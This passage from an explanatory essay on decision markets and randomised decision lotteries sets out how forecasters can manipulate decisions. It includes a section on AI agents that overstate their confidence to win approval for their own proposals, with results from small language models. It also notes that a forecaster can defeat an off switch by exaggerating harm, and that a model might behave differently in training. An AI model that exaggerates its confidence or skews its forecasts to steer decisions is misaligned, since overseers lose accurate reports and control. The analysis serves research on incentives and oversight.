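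Past decisions are a poor guide to how likely someone is to take an unwelcome option. Someone who takes it 10% of the time has a 39% chance of taking it once or not at all in 20 decisions, and would then conclude that the probability was 5% or less. Rolling a fair die removes this uncertainty because its probabilities are known, but the decision-maker still has to act on the result.

### Exaggerating until the decision-maker refuses

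The obvious way to improve follow-through is to penalise refusal. Suppose the decision-maker loses an amount F whenever it disobeys the lottery. It will then obey only if the drawn action looks worse than its favourite by less than F. However, it can judge that difference only from the forecasts, so the forecaster can still influence whether it obeys.

Suppose a success is worth £200,000, as in the earlier costing, so that B's true shortfall is £50,000. With the penalty F set at £30,000, an honest forecaster can expect the decision-maker to refuse any draw of B. The decision-maker is then certain to take A, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.693/0.9 = −0.770. If the forecaster instead reports A at 5% and B at 25%, A seems to fall short by £40,000. The decision-maker refuses every draw of A, so the false 5% is never scored, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.562/0.9 = −0.625.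 The forecaster therefore still gains by lying, despite the penalty.

Raising F to £60,000 covers the true shortfall, so the decision-maker would obey a draw of B after an honest report. But a forecaster who reports A at zero and B at 31% makes A appear to fall short by £62,000, which is more than F, so the decision-maker would refuse a draw of A. The forecaster expects a score of about −0.635 from this report, compared with −1.255 from an honest one. Part of the gain comes from avoiding a test, because log scores are never positive and an extra test can only lower the total.

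If the scores are positive, the forecaster wants more tests, so it may overstate a bad action's chances to get that action tested. With the quadratic score and F at £30,000, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.556, because the decision-maker will never test B. If the forecaster instead reports A at 45% and B at just over 30%, the gap looks slightly smaller than £30,000. The decision-maker then follows a draw of either action, and the forecaster expects about 1.115. The decision-maker keeps promises that cost it £50,000, believing that they cost less than £30,000.

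Adjusting the score can't remove both temptations. Chen and colleagues proved that strict honesty from a lone forecaster is possible only if very few reports exclude an action. But a decision-maker who refuses any action that looks worse by more than F excludes actions after a whole range of reports.

The penalty works if F is larger than any shortfall the forecaster could report. In the example, the largest possible shortfall is £200,000, the difference between certain success and certain failure, so a penalty above that amount makes the decision-maker follow every draw.

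No such ceiling exists when an action might do unlimited harm. If a decision-maker will never risk an action likely to cause human extinction, the forecaster can eliminate any action by claiming it would cause extinction. Even someone who accepted a tiny chance of such an action in advance would probably refuse to take it once the lottery had picked it, and the forecaster can foresee that refusal.

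The false claim doesn't have to be extreme. Suppose a forecaster adds a 0.1% chance of a £50 billion loss to an otherwise honest forecast. The decision-maker has good reason to take even a small risk of disaster seriously. The action now looks £50 million worse, and few decision-makers have agreed to a penalty that large. If someone tests the forecast anyway and no disaster follows, the forecaster's log score is only 0.001 lower than an honest forecast would have earned.

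### How people react to random choices

In the theory, people refuse a draw out of self-interest. They may also dislike deciding by chance, which could make them refuse a draw even when following it would do them little harm, or object to using a lottery at all. Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people disapprove of randomised experiments on policies and treatments.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants from three populations, covering nine areas of life. In the basic design, one group judged a plan to give everyone policy A, a second judged a plan to give everyone policy B, and a third judged an experiment that assigned people to A or B at random. For example, a school system might motivate teachers with bonuses, with extra holiday, or with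 one or the other at random. Participants often approved of both policies but disapproved of the experiment, even when nobody had any reason to think one policy better than the other.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that most of this effect comes from comparing averages. Suppose an experiment gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts, and 30% of people can't eat dairy while a different 30% can't eat peanuts. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of people, but the experiment is unacceptable to 60%, even though nobody minds the experiment as such. The right comparison is between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less.

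Meyer and colleagues' participants had each rated only one plan, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to reconstruct this comparison. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the scenarios, found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings, and used it to pair up the original answers. The experiments averaged 3.48, and the less popular policy in each pair averaged 3.44. This near-tie depends slightly on the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.33, the less popular policy would average 3.51, just above the experiments.

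Dietvorst and colleagues criticise the design of the other two scenarios. In one, a hospital director can use either posters or badges to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Only participants who read the experimental version learn that the director had both and chose to withhold one from some doctors. In the other, a Doctor Jones gives half of his patients one blood-pressure drug and half another. Only the experimental version makes him seem unsure of the right treatment, and he might be running a medical trial without permission. Meyer's team did not accept that its original analysis had a problem.

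The team then ran five preregistered studies in which the same people judged both the policies and the experiment. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020). This design answers the statistical objection, but Dietvorst and colleagues had already said that it would not address their complaints about the wording of some scenarios.

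Later replications have not settled how general the effect is. Nina Mazar and colleagues ran one direct replication and six looser ones in 2023 and concluded that the effect is neither generalisable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the direct replication reproduced the effect. The looser replications changed several things at once, such as the number of hospitals to judge and the number of questions about each. The effect appeared on some measures but not others, so it is unclear which changes mattered.

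The two camps' conclusions about a decision lottery differ less than their dispute suggests. If Meyer and colleagues are right, people may object to a lottery even when every option in it is acceptable. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, people will dislike the lottery about as much as they dislike its worst option, and a lottery with full support has to include the worst option available. Such a lottery also includes every option that anyone objects to, so if 20 actions are each unacceptable to a different 5% of the people affected, everyone will object to something in it.

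The studies are only indirect evidence of how the decision-maker would behave. Onlookers judged somebody else's experiment, and the studies didn't test whether a person in charge would carry out an unwelcome draw. A trial also divides people between two options whose merits are still unknown, while a decision lottery picks one action for everybody after the forecasts have identified a better one, which probably makes a bad draw harder to obey. On the other hand, Doctor Jones gave each drug to half of his patients, and people might tolerate a 1% chance of a bad option more easily than an even split.

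### A penalty that somebody else holds

The simplest device is a deposit. The decision-maker places money with a third party, who returns it if the decision-maker obeys the draw and otherwise gives it to a charity. This can be cheap for an ordinary business decision. In the £200,000 example, a deposit of slightly more than £200,000 exceeds any shortfall that the forecaster could report. If money costs 5% a year and the third party holds the deposit for a month, until the decision-maker acts, the deposit costs about £800.

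The third party has to be able to verify both the draw and the action. The action is often hard to verify because a decision-maker can obey in name only. A manager might hire the slower developer and then give the work to somebody else. The outcome would then be poor evidence of how the developer would have performed if given the work, so the forecaster would expect a misleading test. The parties might also renegotiate after the draw, because the decision-maker could save £50,000 by refusing to follow it and would gladly pay the third party part of that to keep quiet. The third party therefore needs a reputation to protect, or no power to waive the penalty.

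A deposit is useless if the drawn action looks catastrophic. The decision-maker can't deposit more than it owns, and if it believes that obeying would destroy everything it owns, it will rightly give up the deposit instead.

### Reputation over repeated decisions

A decision-maker that expects to need more forecasts later may follow a bad draw to keep its forecasters' trust. Suppose that without trustworthy forecasts it could only toss a coin between A and B, which gives a 37.5% chance of success. With honest forecasts and a 90/10 lottery, the chance is 47.5%. If a success is worth £200,000, trust is worth £20,000 per decision before payments to the forecaster. Following a draw of B costs £50,000. If a single refusal would end the trust permanently, the decision-maker gains by following the draw when at least three more such decisions lie ahead, ignoring interest. The most extreme forecast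 would make B look £200,000 worse than A, and the decision-maker would then need ten such decisions ahead for forecasters to believe it would still follow the draw.

This works only if forecasters notice refusals. If the draws are private, forecasters have to judge from the actions alone. An obedient decision-maker with a 10% floor has a 12% chance of getting no unwelcome draws in 20 decisions, so a run of 20 decisions without an unwelcome action is only weak evidence of refusal. With a 0.1% floor, the chance of such a run falls to 5% only after about 3,000 decisions. A low floor keeps the expected loss small, but the decision-maker then almost never has a chance to show that it keeps its word.

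Protecting a reputation is not enough reason to follow a draw that leads to catastrophe. If following the draw would lose £50 billion and trust is worth £20,000 per decision, the decision-maker would need 2.5 million future decisions to justify following it. If the catastrophe would leave nobody to make future decisions, reputation has no value.

### A draw that everyone can check

Private draws also let a decision-maker cheat by secretly redrawing after a result they don't like and reporting only the second result. With a 10% floor, one such redraw after each unwelcome result reduces the true probability of the worse-looking action from 10% to 1%. That action's weight in the forecaster's expected payment falls to 0.1.

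In a 2020 paper, Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction *credible* if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that no bidder would notice. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, the auctioneer could invent a bid just below the winner's and collect more money. A decision-maker who secretly redraws a decision lottery also breaks the rules in a way that no one would notice.

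A decision-maker can't secretly ignore a bad draw if both the rule and the random number are public. Before collecting forecasts, it publishes a rule for choosing an action from the forecasts and a random number. The number comes from a source it can't influence, such as the national lottery on a named date. The draw must take place after the forecasts close, because a forecaster who knew the number could work out which action each report would lead to. Once the number is drawn, anyone can calculate which action the rule requires.

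A public random draw makes a refusal visible, and a deposit or a reputation can deter refusal only if others can see it. But the draw itself gives the decision-maker no reason to follow it. If it selects a catastrophic action, everyone will see the decision-maker refuse, and most of them will approve.

### Handing the decision to a machine

The decision-maker can also give up the power to refuse a draw. An automated system could collect the forecasts, make the draw and carry out the result before anyone can intervene. The system could use separate AI modules to suggest actions, supply conditional forecasts and judge how good the predicted outcomes are. Because no person reads the forecasts before the system acts, nobody is tempted to overrule the draw. A trained forecaster's behaviour might still depend less on this arrangement than on what happened during its training.

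Delegating to software suits frequent decisions that the software can carry out by itself, such as choosing which version of a web page to show. It helps less with decisions that need people's cooperation, since software that selects the slower developer can't make a reluctant manager use them properly.

This device comes the closest of all to full commitment, which makes it the most dangerous when an action is catastrophic, because the system takes that action if the lottery picks it. The natural safeguard is an off switch, but a forecaster will expect somebody to use the switch whenever an action looks terrible enough, and the forecaster can make an action look terrible. An automatic block on any action whose predicted harm exceeds some limit has the same weakness. The limit has the same role as F, and the forecaster can get an action blocked by reporting a harm just above it.

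A narrower safeguard is to remove particular actions from the system before the forecaster reports anything. The forecaster then can't influence which actions are removed, but it also has no incentive to be accurate about them.

### Bluffing

Chen and colleagues note that forecasters will be honest if they believe the scoring will reward honesty. A decision-maker could therefore promise a lottery, collect honest forecasts and then always take the best action. In the A/B example, this would raise the decision-maker's chance of success from 47.5% to 50% if the forecasters believed the promise.

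The bluff can work against a forecaster that believes promises without question. A forecaster that works through the five steps above will see that the decision-maker has no reason to obey the draw, and will believe the promise only if it knows of something that enforces it, such as a deposit or a public draw. But with that enforcement, the decision-maker can't bluff. Private draws make bluffing easier, which also makes the original promise harder to believe.

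Bluffing also cheats the forecasters. In the market for the two developers, a trader who corrects only A's price gets paid only if the manager hires A. If the manager secretly always hires B, the trader earns nothing for accurate information. Traders who suspect this will stop correcting the prices of unpopular options, even though the lottery was supposed to keep those prices accurate.

Unlike the other devices, bluffing lets the decision-maker get a forecast for a catastrophic action without anyone taking the action. But a bluff is also least likely to succeed when the action is catastrophic. A forecaster may be unsure whether a manager would hire a slower developer to keep a promise, but it will have little doubt that the manager would refuse to blow up the factory.

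### When keeping the promise is wise

When the loss is moderate, a decision-maker can have good reasons to follow a bad draw, even though the draw itself brings only a loss. It may need the forecasters' trust again, or it may have promised to follow the draw in return for their work. A decision-maker who would follow the draw can also get honest forecasts that a less reliable one can't. If the expected loss was worth accepting before the draw, regret after an unlucky result doesn't show that the promise was a mistake.

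A bad draw is hardest to follow when the forecaster believed the decision-maker's promise to obey the lottery. In that case the forecast is probably honest, so an action it describes as disastrous probably is. If the forecaster expected the decision-maker to refuse, the description may be a lie and the action may be safe. The decision-maker sees the same forecast either way, and it can't conclude that the forecaster is exaggerating without also accepting that the lottery failed to produce honest advice.

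If the draw selects an action that is forecast to end in catastrophe, the decision-maker should refuse to carry it out. By breaking its promise it would lose some future advice, or a deposit, but the harm would be far worse. It also shouldn't have made the promise, because the forecaster could foresee the refusal and would have had little reason to be honest about that action. A decision-maker can avoid this position by asking, before it announces a lottery, whether it would carry out each action on the list even if the forecast for that action were as bad as a forecaster could make it. If it would refuse one, that action's true probability may be zero after the reports that matter most, whatever probability the decision-maker announces.

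## Forecasters with other motives, limited means or learned behaviour

The earlier proof that weighting rewards honesty may not apply to the forecaster, even if the decision-maker follows every draw. Human forecasters may have an interest in the decision, dislike risk or, in a market, plan to trade again later. An AI system that learned its behaviour in training may not be maximising an expected payment.

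### A private interest in the decision

Suppose the forecaster in the A/B example has a cousin who would get the contract for B. The decision-maker uses the 90/10 rule and the weighted log score, so an honest forecaster expects a score of −1.255. To make B look better while losing as little expected score as possible, the forecaster would report both actions at 37.5%, with B very slightly higher. This lie lowers the expected score by 0.068, to −1.323, and raises B's chance of being taken from 10% to 90%. The forecaster gains by lying if having B taken is worth more to them than 0.068/0.8, or about 0.085 units of score.

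If a score unit is worth £1,000, an interest of just over £85 is enough to motivate the lie. The lie lowers the chance of success from 47.5% to 27.5%. A decision-maker who values success at £200,000 therefore loses £40,000 on average.

A smaller interest can reverse only a closer call. Under the quadratic score, the cheapest lie that reverses the ranking of two actions with chances of success a and b costs (a − b)². If the forecaster values the worse action at v and the floor is f, the lie pays when

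(1 − 2f) × v > (a − b)²

With v at 0.01 and a 10% floor, the forecaster will reverse the ranking only if the two actions are within about nine percentage points of each other. Quadrupling every score halves this gap. No finite score eliminates it, but the remaining lies are about actions that are nearly equally good.

Larger scores quickly become expensive. To deter a forecaster with a £10,000 interest in the A/B example, the decision-maker would have to raise the score unit from £1,000 to about £118,000. In the earlier market, which opened at 50%, the average payment would then be about £15,500. If the decision-maker drew B and B failed, it would owe about £480,000, although a success is worth only £200,000.

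The decision-maker can instead make the lottery more even, so that a lie changes the probabilities less. If each option has at least a 40% chance of being chosen, the forecaster needs an interest of about £340 to gain from lying. However, the decision-maker then takes B 40% of the time even after an honest report.

A smooth lottery reduces the decision-maker's loss from manipulation. Under the 90/10 rule, a forecaster who reverses the ranking raises their preferred action's probability by 80 percentage points at once. Under a *softmax* rule, each action's probability is proportional to e^(λu), where u is its forecast chance of success and λ sets how strongly the rule favours the better-looking action. With λ at 8.8, honest reports in the A/B example again give B a 10% chance. A forecaster with an interest of 0.085 units, scored by the weighted quadratic rule, does best by reporting A at 47.7%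 and B at 27.3%. This raises B's chance to only 14% and lowers the decision-maker's chance of success by about one percentage point, compared with 20 under the 90/10 rule.

Boutilier (2011) suggested in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that a softmax rule could make honesty optimal if the score penalised misreports steeply enough. The example shows why a smooth lottery still leads to constant small misreports in place of occasional large ones. As with the unweighted lottery, the penalty shrinks faster than the benefit as the misreport gets smaller, so a small enough misreport always benefits the forecaster.

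### Paying the forecaster to be indifferent

Boutilier's main proposal is a *compensation rule*, which subtracts the forecaster's private benefit from its payment. In his example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low and in a banquet hall if it is high, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

Suppose the mayor's threshold is 40%, the forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of rain, and a booking at the hall is worth £50 to the forecaster. With the quadratic score at £1,000 per unit, reporting just over 40% costs the forecaster £20 on average but gains £50. If the mayor pays £50 less whenever she books the hall, the forecaster has nothing to gain from exaggerating the chance of rain. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal in this setting is a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision.

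The mayor's problem is easier than the one in the A/B example, because she will see whether it rains wherever she holds the ceremony. She can check the forecast after either decision, so she doesn't need a lottery. When only the chosen action produces an outcome, the decision-maker needs both the lottery and the deduction. If it draws action a and outcome i occurs, it can pay

S(p(a), i) / r(a) − v(a)

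where v(a) is the forecaster's private benefit from a. It divides the score by r(a) but not the deduction, because the forecaster receives the benefit exactly when the decision-maker makes the deduction. The two cancel in every draw, leaving the ordinary weighted score. In the example with the cousin, the decision-maker would deduct £85 each time it took B.

As with weighting, the forecaster doesn't need to know the decision rule in advance, but it must be able to verify which decision the decision-maker took. The mayor can therefore keep her threshold secret. Without the deduction, secrecy would make lying riskier but would not stop it, because a forecaster with a good guess about the threshold could still gain on average.

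The harder requirement is that the decision-maker know the forecaster's interests, but Boutilier shows that moderate errors about them do limited damage. Suppose the mayor knows what each option is worth to the forecaster to within a £20 range and always deducts the midpoint. The forecaster can then gain at most £20 by lying, so with the quadratic score at £1,000 per unit, the best lie moves the rain forecast by at most 10 percentage points. If she narrows the range to £5, the limit falls to five points. A lie of this size matters only if the true forecast is close to her threshold, where she is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall. Boutilier therefore suggests a score that penalises misreports most heavily near the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

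Forecasters with large interests may also refuse to take part. If the weather forecaster expects the mayor to book the hall anyway, the forecaster would only risk losing the £50 by giving advice. To be sure that an expert will take part, the decision-maker may have to pay as much as the largest difference between the expert's benefits from any two decisions. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests are small or match the decision-maker's own, or employees whose job requires them to answer.

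Markets make this more expensive. The organiser of an ordinary market pays only for the total improvement in the forecast, but traders with private interests may each need a separate payment. Boutilier finds that the subsidy grows in proportion to the number of traders, even if they have the same interests. He also assumes that the organiser knows those interests, which is unrealistic for an open market with anonymous traders.

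### An agent that wants its own proposals approved

AI agents that ask permission before acting can have a similar conflict of interest. A coding agent might report 92% confidence in a proposed change, and the developer might approve it only if that figure is high enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that earns a score for accurate confidence and a further reward for getting approval. They prove that if some tasks are too hard for the agent to do reliably, it can't always choose the most useful action while also reporting its confidence accurately and acting without being stopped.

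Let x be the agent's reported confidence, q the true chance of success and g(x) the probability of approval. Apart from a constant, the agent's expected payoff is

−(x − q)² + k × g(x)

where k is the value of approval relative to the weight on accuracy. Suppose the developer approves any report of at least 70% and the true chance is 50%. Claiming 70% costs the agent 0.04, so it exaggerates if k is larger than that.

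Lovén and colleagues say that the randomised method of Chen and colleagues is "unavailable when the stake is intrinsic to the agent". This is correct if the developer has only the lottery and the score. Weighting divides the score that the developer gives, but it can't divide the agent's reward from acting. Lovén and colleagues prove that adding a smooth function of the report to a strictly proper score preserves strict honesty only if the function is constant. A lottery can therefore keep this agent fully honest only by approving the same share of proposals whatever the agent reports.

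However, Lovén and colleagues assume that the developer can't make side payments. If the developer can subtract k whenever it approves a proposal, the agent has no reason to exaggerate, as in Boutilier's rule. A developer who deliberately rewarded autonomy during training knows the size of that reward and can subtract it or stop giving it. But if the agent learned to prefer acting unsupervised and nobody noticed, nobody knows how much to subtract.

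Even without side payments, giving the accuracy score more weight limits the exaggeration. When approval rises smoothly with reported confidence, the agent overstates its confidence by roughly half of k times the slope of g. If k is 0.1 and the slope is 2, the overstatement is about 10 percentage points. Multiplying the score's weight by ten reduces the overstatement to about one point.

The developer can also make good decisions from exaggerated reports. Suppose it wants to approve only proposals with at least a 70% chance of success, and knows that k is 0.04. An agent will exaggerate by up to 20 percentage points to get approval, so the developer should set the threshold at 90%. Agents with a true chance between 70% and 90% will all claim 90%, while those below 70% would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval, so the developer approves exactly the proposals it wants.

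This works only while k is at most 0.09. Above that, some agents below 70% will claim to be certain, and the developer can't set a threshold above 100%. A lottery can then help. Suppose k is 0.16 and there are two agents, one with a 65% chance of success and one with a 90% chance. Both will claim 100% if approval requires it. If the developer instead approves a quarter of the proposals with a reported confidence between 65% and 99%, and all those at 100%, the weaker agent does better by honestly reporting 65%, which is worth 0.04 to it, than by claiming certainty, which is worth 0.0375. The stronger agent still claims 100% and always gets approval, but the developer now approves only a quarter of the weaker agent's proposals.

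Lovén and colleagues also suggest taking the forecast from a separate critic that gains nothing from approval. This removes the conflict of interest, provided the critic knows as much about the proposal as the agent does. If the critic's estimates are slightly noisy, some proposals close to the threshold will get the wrong decision.

### Forecasters who dislike risk or lack money

Weighting preserves the average payment, but a low floor makes payments rare and very large. A risk-averse forecaster will want to reduce that variation, even if it has no interest in the decision, and can do so by making a less extreme forecast.

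Suppose the market for B opens at 50% and a trader believes that B has a 25% chance of success. The trader has £100,000, and a score unit is worth £1,000. The trader also has logarithmic utility, a standard model of moderate risk aversion in which each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. The table shows where this trader would leave the forecast for B, assuming the chance of taking B is fixed.

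| Chance of taking B | Forecast under the weighted log score | Forecast when the trader buys securities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 26% |
| 10% | 27% | 30% |
| 1% | 37% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 48% | 49% |

The trader corrects most of the error when B has a 10% chance of being taken, but barely moves the forecast from its opening value when the chance is 0.1%. The decision-maker therefore can't keep lowering the floor and expect equally good forecasts, even if it has enough money to cover every payment. Several traders with the same information would together correct more of the error, because each would bear only part of the risk.

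A trader with little money may not be able to afford the deposit. Under the weighted score with a 1% chance of taking B, the full correction requires a deposit of £69,300. If that chance is 0.1%, a trader with £100,000 could not cover the deposit for a forecast below about 45%, even if they were willing to take the risk.

Wang and Pfeiffer's securities solve the deposit problem, because buyers can't lose more than they pay at the start. When B has a 1% chance of being drawn, the trader pays only £693 to make the full correction. The securities pay out about £110,000 if the decision-maker draws B and B fails, and nothing otherwise.

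The securities worsen the problem of risk aversion, as the last column of the table shows. Wang and Pfeiffer show that a trader who buys securities gets the weighted score plus a gamble on the draw that breaks even on average. In this example, the trader loses the whole £693 if the lottery picks A, even if the forecast about B was perfect. Under the weighted score, the trader would have lost nothing. Traders can remove the extra gamble by selling equal numbers of securities on every outcome of B, but they might then owe money after the draw and would need a deposit again.

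Another way to deal with risk aversion is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, a method that experimental economists use for other kinds of forecast. If S lies between 0 and 1, the decision-maker can give the forecaster a prize with probability f × S / r(a), where f is the smallest probability of any action. This probability never exceeds one, and a forecaster who cares only about winning wants the highest total chance of the prize, whatever its attitude to risk. But the incentive is weak when f is low. If f is 1% and the quadratic score is suitably scaled, the reversing lie with the smallest penalty in the A/B example lowers the chance of winning by about 0.03 percentage points, which is worth only about £31 even if the prize is £100,000.

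### Traders who return

Risk aversion makes a trader say too little. A trader who can return later may say something false to mislead the others and then profit by correcting them.

Suppose B's market again opens at 50% and the first trader believes the true chance is 25%. Under the quadratic score, honestly moving the forecast straight to 25% earns 0.125 on average. Instead, the trader raises the forecast to 60%. A second trader takes this as good news about B and raises it to 70%, and the first trader then lowers it to 25%. By the first trader's estimate, the false move loses 0.12 and the correction earns 0.405. The total of 0.285 is 0.16 more than the honest move earns, and the difference comes from the second trader.

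Weighting doesn't change these averages, so it neither causes nor prevents the bluff. If the market closes before the first trader returns, B would stand at 70%, and a decision-maker who favours the better-looking action would usually choose B, even though A is actually twice as likely to succeed.

Traders in a decision market can also mislead one another about one action to profit from trading on another. Boutilier mentions work by Dimitrov and Sami on traders who misreport in one market to gain an advantage in another. In a decision market, a trader could understate action A's chances to make others more pessimistic about action B as well, then profit from correcting B's price.

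The simplest protection against bluffing is to let each person trade only once, as Boutilier assumes in his analysis of markets. A trader then has no later chance to profit from other people's mistakes. But traders who learn something new after their only trade can't add it, and the organiser has to stop them from opening second accounts. If the other traders expect bluffs, they will respond less to each price change, which makes bluffing less profitable but also slows the spread of honest information.

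### Vaguely described actions

Suppose Hudson's diner describes the options only loosely, asking how likely a good meal is if they choose a burger and how likely if they choose pizza. If the lottery picks a burger, the diner still has to choose a restaurant, and the forecast may influence that choice.

Suppose a burger is good 50% of the time at an independent restaurant and 10% of the time at a cheap chain. A diner pays for the independent restaurant if the forecast chance of a good burger is 50%, and goes to the chain if it is 10%. Either forecast is accurate once the diner acts on it, so both are honest, but the expected log score is −0.693 for the first and −0.325 for the second. The forecaster therefore scores better by predicting 10% and sending the diner to the chain.

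Inverse-probability weighting can't prevent this, because it cancels only the forecaster's influence over whether the diner has a burger or pizza. The forecast for burgers also changes what "having a burger" means.

Listing every dish at every restaurant would solve the problem, but would produce the long list of actions described earlier. The diner could instead fix the details before seeing any forecasts, for example by deciding that "burger" means the cheeseburger at the independent restaurant. This leaves fewer actions to randomise over, but may exclude the best meal.

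A third possibility is to decide in stages. The diner could first choose among ten restaurants and then among thirty dishes at the selected restaurant, which requires 40 forecasts instead of 300. But a forecaster that advises on both stages can use its advice about the dishes to make its earlier forecast about the restaurant more accurate, for example by steering the diner towards a dish that is reliably bad. Using a different forecaster for each stage would remove the motive to do this, provided the two don't cooperate.

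### Forecasters shaped by training

The forecaster discussed so far works out which report will score best, but a trained model may never make this calculation. Its behaviour depends on which reports earned good scores during training, and developers can score a forecast about an action only if somebody took that action.

An action with a 1% floor is tested about once in 100 decisions. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, 600 tests are enough to detect confidence exaggerated by 10 percentage points, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. For actions at the 1% floor, 600 tests would take about 60,000 decisions. A model can learn from similar actions in other decisions, so it may not need 600 tests of each action, but its forecasts for rarely tested actions then depend on how well it generalises.

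Weighting corrects the average training signal but makes it noisier. When an action with a 1% probability is drawn, its weight is 100, so one unlucky outcome can affect the model as much as 100 ordinary cases. Developers may want to cap the weights, but this has the same effect as refusing to follow some draws. In the A/B example with a 1% floor, a cap of 10 reduces the unlikely action's average weight from 1 to 0.1. An honest forecaster then has an expected score of −0.749, while one that reports about 27% for both actions, with B slightly higher, has a higher expected score of −0.645.

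Developers can reduce the noise more safely by training the model on decisions where mistakes do little harm, with every action equally likely to be chosen. They can then use the model with a lower minimum probability for each action when the stakes are higher. This relies on the model behaving the same way in both settings, but a model that can tell them apart might not.

The training method also affects whether the model learns to manipulate decisions. In ordinary supervised training, developers adjust the model to bring each forecast closer to the observed outcome. They treat the action as given, so they don't reward a forecast for leading to a predictable action. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever behaviour preceded a high score, including any influence on the decision. Selecting the version of a model with the best record in use, the mistake described earlier, also rewards such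 influence.

*Decision Market Based Learning for Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) is an early test of learned behaviour. A contextual bandit is a repeated choice in which the learner sees some information about the situation, picks an option and observes only that option's result. In the paper's simulations, each agent had part of the information and learned from its score in a decision market. With weighted scores and a randomised rule, the group learned as efficiently as one agent with all the information. With deterministic rules, the agents learned to manipulate decisions, although nobody had programmed them to do so. The agents were not language models.

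Lovén and colleagues tested selection in language models by giving 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and generating up to 32 answers to each. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words in each answer. A program then selected one answer per task, using an accuracy score plus a bonus if the confidence exceeded a threshold.

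Without the bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers roughly halved the average squared error of the confidence figures compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the error was 41% higher than with no bonus. When the threshold was 70%, about 66% of the selected confidence figures for tasks with a true success rate below 70% were between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% without selection. The same tests on two other small models supported the same conclusions.

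This shows that selecting for approval favours exaggerated confidence. But the program made the selections using known correct answers, and the models learned nothing. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether training a model on a reward for approval produces the same pattern.

Their theory gives some reason to expect it. They prove that, for one common way of adding random variation to a model's reports, training pushes an honest model towards exaggeration whenever approval has any value. A learner that makes only tiny changes may remain honest under a sharp approval threshold, because a slight exaggeration lowers its accuracy score without gaining approval and it never tries a large enough lie. The same applies to the 90/10 rule in the cousin example, where a lie helps the forecaster only if it is large enough to reverse the ranking. The softmax rule makes large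 lies less attractive but rewards every small step away from honesty, which makes dishonesty easier to learn.

Extremely unlikely actions raise a further difficulty for training. Suppose an action has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the developers promise to multiply its score by 10⁴⁰. In theory, the weight cancels out the low probability, so the forecaster should be honest. But a system that had made a trillion decisions a second since the beginning of the universe would almost certainly never have selected the action. The weight would never have affected the model, so training for that action would be the same as under the max rule.

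A more capable forecaster that understands the scoring rule and wants a high score could work out that honesty maximises its expected score, even for an action it has never seen anyone take. But it could also doubt that the decision-maker would really take the action, or that anyone could award a score multiplied by 10⁴⁰, and training in which the action is never taken gives it no reason to believe either.

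## What to do when an action must never be taken

A lottery can't produce honest advice about an action that the decision-maker would refuse to take. The decision-maker can remove the action before asking for forecasts and randomise over the remaining actions, or replace the lottery with another way of paying for advice.

### Removing actions in advance

In Wang and Pfeiffer's decision markets, the guarantee of honesty covers a list of actions that the decision-maker fixes at the start, so leaving an action off the list doesn't weaken the guarantee. Suppose a company choosing between A and B could also take a third action, C, which might blow up its factory. If the company removes C from the list before collecting forecasts, the forecaster still does best by reporting honestly on A and B, and no report can lead the company to choose C.

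The ban must be based on something the forecaster can't influence, such as a law, an engineering limit or the judgement of a safety reviewer who earns a flat fee. The company learns nothing about C, so it may ban an action that was safe and better than A. It may also overlook a danger, so it should list only the actions it would carry out even after the worst possible forecast. It also has to describe each action precisely, since "expand the plant" could include expanding it without a safety inspection.

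The protection disappears if the ban depends on the forecasts. Suppose the company drops any action with a forecast chance of disaster above 1%, and A and B are both harmless. Under the weighted log score, an honest forecaster has an expected score of −1.255. If the forecaster instead falsely reports a 2% chance of disaster for A, the company drops A and takes B. Only the forecast for B then counts, which raises the forecaster's expected score to −0.562.

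The quadratic score gives the forecaster an incentive to keep a dangerous action in the lottery. An action with a 5% chance of disaster and a 95% chance of going well adds about 0.90 to the forecaster's expected payment if the company keeps it, and nothing if the company drops it. The forecaster can keep the action in by reporting the danger as 0.9%, and loses only 0.003 in accuracy by doing so.

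A ban can also depend on earlier forecasts. If the company uses this year's forecasts for untested actions to draw up next year's list, a forecaster who expects to advise again can get an action banned next year by predicting a bad outcome for it this year.

### Paying for a recommendation

A decision-maker who only needs to know the best action can ask for a recommendation instead of forecasts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the company choosing between solar and wind energy could offer a single expert a percentage of the profit and ask which to build. The expert would want the same thing as the company, so the company could always follow the advice without using a lottery. If a success is worth £200,000 and the expert gets 1% of it, recommending A earns the expert £1,000 on average and recommending B earns £500.

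Chen and colleagues also worked out which preferences allow this. A decision-maker ranks the distributions over outcomes that its actions would lead to. Apart from a technical condition, a payment that always produces the best recommendation exists if and only if some convex function gives higher values to the distributions the decision-maker prefers.

The reason is the geometry described earlier, in which the expected payments from the best reports form a convex surface. The expert recommends the action that is highest on this surface, so the heights of the actions must follow the decision-maker's order of preference.

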